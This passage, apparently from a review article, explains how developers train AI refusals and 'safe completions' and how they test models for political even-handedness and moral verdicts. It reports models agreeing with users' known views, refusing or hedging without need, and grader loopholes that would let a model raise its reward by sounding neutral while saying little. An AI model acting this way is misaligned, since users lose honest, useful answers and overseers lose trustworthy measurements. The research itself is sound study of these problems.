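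For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with "safe completions". In the supervised stage, a model with the safety policy in its prompt writes example answers, choosing between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. OpenAI then trains the new model on those answers with the policy removed from the prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Minor violations lower the safety score less than serious ones, and a refusal can earn helpfulness points if it includes a reason or suggests something safer.

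Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and general guidance scores 0.6, and both are perfectly safe. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness, but the safety grader might pass it with a 1 or fail it with a 0. If the only alternative is a bare refusal, the full answer has the higher expected reward when it is more than 10% likely to pass. If the model can also offer general guidance, that threshold rises to 60%. Rewarding general guidance therefore discourages bare refusals and also makes the model more careful about answering in full.

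Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the other model's, but the gains on other requests were small.

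Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on both safety and helpfulness, though those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

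But a higher helpfulness score does not necessarily mean a more direct reply. The four-point scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to general safety education that does not help with the user's task. Some of the improvement on malicious requests could therefore come from replacing short refusals with longer warnings. The team did not count hedges or caveats.

Other researchers try to improve a model's refusals without changing what it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, aims to steer the model's replies toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

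### How developers test for political neutrality

Developers have also begun to measure neutrality on political questions, partly under outside pressure. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. When Anthropic published its neutrality test that November, Fortune (2025) linked the timing to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

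OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking grades the replies for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
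- covering one side selectively where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores indicating less bias. The older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mostly in replies to charged prompts, especially liberal ones, and unjustified refusals were rare. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the commitment to objectivity by default but gives no newer scores.

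Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as requests for essays supporting each party's healthcare policy. A Claude model grades whether the two replies are equally thorough, whether each acknowledges the other side, and whether the tested model refuses. The table shows results from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) for the four models with figures on all three measures.

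| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often but differed by 30 points in even-handedness, so caveats and equal treatment are evidently separate qualities. The most even-handed models in the table still left opposing views out of more than half of their replies, mostly because users had asked them to argue for one side.

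Even-handedness has changed little in newer Claude models. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Much of the gain in even-handedness came from more equal treatment of requests for political humor and persuasion.

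An automated grader can rate an evasive answer as balanced. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as an alternative grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. GPT-5 and the main grader differed most on Llama 4. If a developer used such a grader to compute rewards, a model could raise its score by sounding neutral and saying little.

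*Clash of Languages* (2026), an independent study, applies Anthropic's criteria to replies in different languages. It uses "hedging" to mean what Anthropic calls acknowledging opposing perspectives, and subtracts the hedging on requests for one side from the hedging on requests for the other. A difference of zero shows equal treatment, but a model that never hedges and one that always does would both score zero.

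### Who gets an answer

The developers' tests vary the slant of the request, but a model may also treat users differently once it knows their views. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In most of them, the simulated user first revealed an opinion in small talk. The user then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted replies as refusals if they discussed the question without taking a position.

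On abortion, GPT gave every type of user an answer that matched their view. Google's open model Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with other users, while Grok agreed only with conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave the same firm answer whatever the user believed. Grok accommodated climate skeptics the most.

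An average would hide these differences, because GPT's answers may look moderate overall even though hardly any user gets a moderate one. The Claude result also shows that a model can treat opposing requests almost equally but opposing users differently, although Timoneda and Anthropic tested different Claude models.

The language of the question can matter as much as the user's politics. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

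### Moral verdicts with and without a forced choice

How often a model takes a side also depends on the format of the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the posts. In most conditions, the instructions asked the model for one of five verdicts, including that it needed more information. In another, the models saw only the post and replied freely, and a separate model sorted their replies into the same five categories.

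When the models could reply freely, they gave no verdict on 21.0% of the unaltered posts, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% under two of the structured formats. They blamed the person asking in 9.2% of verdicts, down from 38.2% under the main structured format, and tended to offer support and practical advice instead. Two people who classified a sample of the free replies agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but agreed on whether the reply blamed the person asking 89% of the time, so the fall in blame is more certain than the exact share of missing verdicts.

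People who ask for advice usually don't supply a list of verdicts to choose from. Someone who behaved badly is therefore much less likely to be told so in an ordinary conversation than a structured test of the same model would suggest.

### Neutral wording and narrow opinions

A model can answer neutrally when allowed to and still give the same opinion nearly every time it has to choose. In the payoff example with a penalty of 2, the neutral reply gets a reward of 0.3, the majority's side 0.1 and the minority's side −1.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three equally often, the policy is neutral 88% of the time. If a survey removes the neutral option, the same policy picks the majority's side more than 99.99% of the time, although 30% of raters hold the other view.

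Similarly, on the moral dilemmas, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of posts under the structured format, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. These figures don't prove that fine-tuning narrowed the models' views, because the sampling setting makes answers less varied and some posts probably have an obvious answer. But they do show that a model can be reluctant to judge in free text and still give highly repeatable verdicts in a structured format.

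Survey studies compare models' answers with the spread of human opinion. Stray and colleagues list the 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues among several that found a mismatch. Dierking and colleagues provide more direct evidence on fine-tuning. In their experiment, longer training toward one cultural value made models choose it more uniformly. Because they rewarded that value deliberately, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can narrow the range of opinions models express, but not whether ordinary preference data does so.

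A model's apparent political position can change with the test. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quadrant of a popular political questionnaire, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Neither result shows how a model would word its answer to an open question.

### Where the neutrality comes from

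Written rules are the best-documented cause of neutral answers. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for replies that match a set of written character traits. One trait, which covers sensitive topics, includes the words "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Another is to reply in a way that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative. These rewards would directly favor neutral answers even if no rater ever punished a partisan one.

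Instructions can also change a model's behavior without further training. Anthropic adds its rules on neutrality to the system prompt on Claude.ai and reports that such prompts can make a substantial difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. A neutral answer from a commercial chatbot is therefore weak evidence about how the chatbot was rewarded in training.

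The effect of example answers is harder to assess. OpenAI's safe-completion examples come from a model given the safety policy, so training on them teaches the new model the written rules before reinforcement learning starts. The controlled experiment changed the examples and the reward together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Disagreement among raters surely explains some of the pattern, but not all of it. Timoneda also had users ask about pineapple on pizza, which divides people too, and every system sided with the user. On abortion, the systems had just as much information about the user's opinion, yet Gemma and, in most cases, Claude declined to take a side. A reward for pleasing the user would favor agreement on both topics, so something else, such as a rule or a heavier penalty, must make abortion different.

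Timoneda suggests that the developer bears the penalty. People can quote a reply about abortion as the company's position, and a model that answers millions of people will occasionally produce an unacceptable one. Refusing avoids that risk but makes the model somewhat less useful. On this account, asymmetry and written rules are parts of the same explanation, because a company that fears a few embarrassing answers more than it values many good ones will write rules that favor neutrality. This would also explain why developers with similar training methods get such different results on abortion.

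The account is plausible but hard to test from outside, because users see only the combined effect of training, system prompts and filters. None of these studies varied the penalty for a partisan answer while keeping the rules and examples fixed.

### The case for neutrality, and where it misleads

The case for neutrality on questions of value is fairly strong. Stray and colleagues argue that a divided society benefits from sources of information that both sides trust, and their data suggest that a balanced reply loses less than 10% of the approval a partisan reply would get from its own side. Anthropic adds that a model which argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect users' independence. This concern matters more as evidence grows that conversations with AI can change political attitudes.

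The argument weakens when the evidence favors one side. Raters' approval reflects what people believe, which may not be true. Suppose 40% of raters reject a well-established finding. With a penalty of 1, stating the finding earns 0.2 in the payoff example and a neutral reply earns 0.3, so training would teach the model to present a settled matter as an open debate. Stray and colleagues tested their definition of neutrality only on questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not on questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that seeking approval from both sides would also encourage factual accuracy, but they have not tested this. Firm answers can also do some good. Timoneda cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%.

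Developers' published rules make a similar distinction. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and to be factually accurate on every topic. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate views exist. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes the heading "No topic is off limits" in the section on politics. The firm answers on climate change suggest that most systems make this distinction, at least on well-known issues.

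The developers' tests discourage refusals more than needless hedging. OpenAI's five kinds of bias do not include excessive qualification, so a reply full of unnecessary caveats could score well as long as it engages with the question. In Anthropic's system card, a higher rate of acknowledging opposing views counts as better, so a model could improve its score by mentioning irrelevant ones.

Another test in the same system card does detect unwarranted neutrality. It asks questions that touch on social stereotypes, such as which of two book club organizers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is "unknown", and Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of such questions correctly. If the text adds that the 22-year-old could not remember members' names, the right answer is the 22-year-old. On questions with enough information to answer, Mythos 5.1 was right 89.9% of the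 time, up from 84.1% for Mythos 5. It was slightly more likely to reply that the answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype than when it would have contradicted one.
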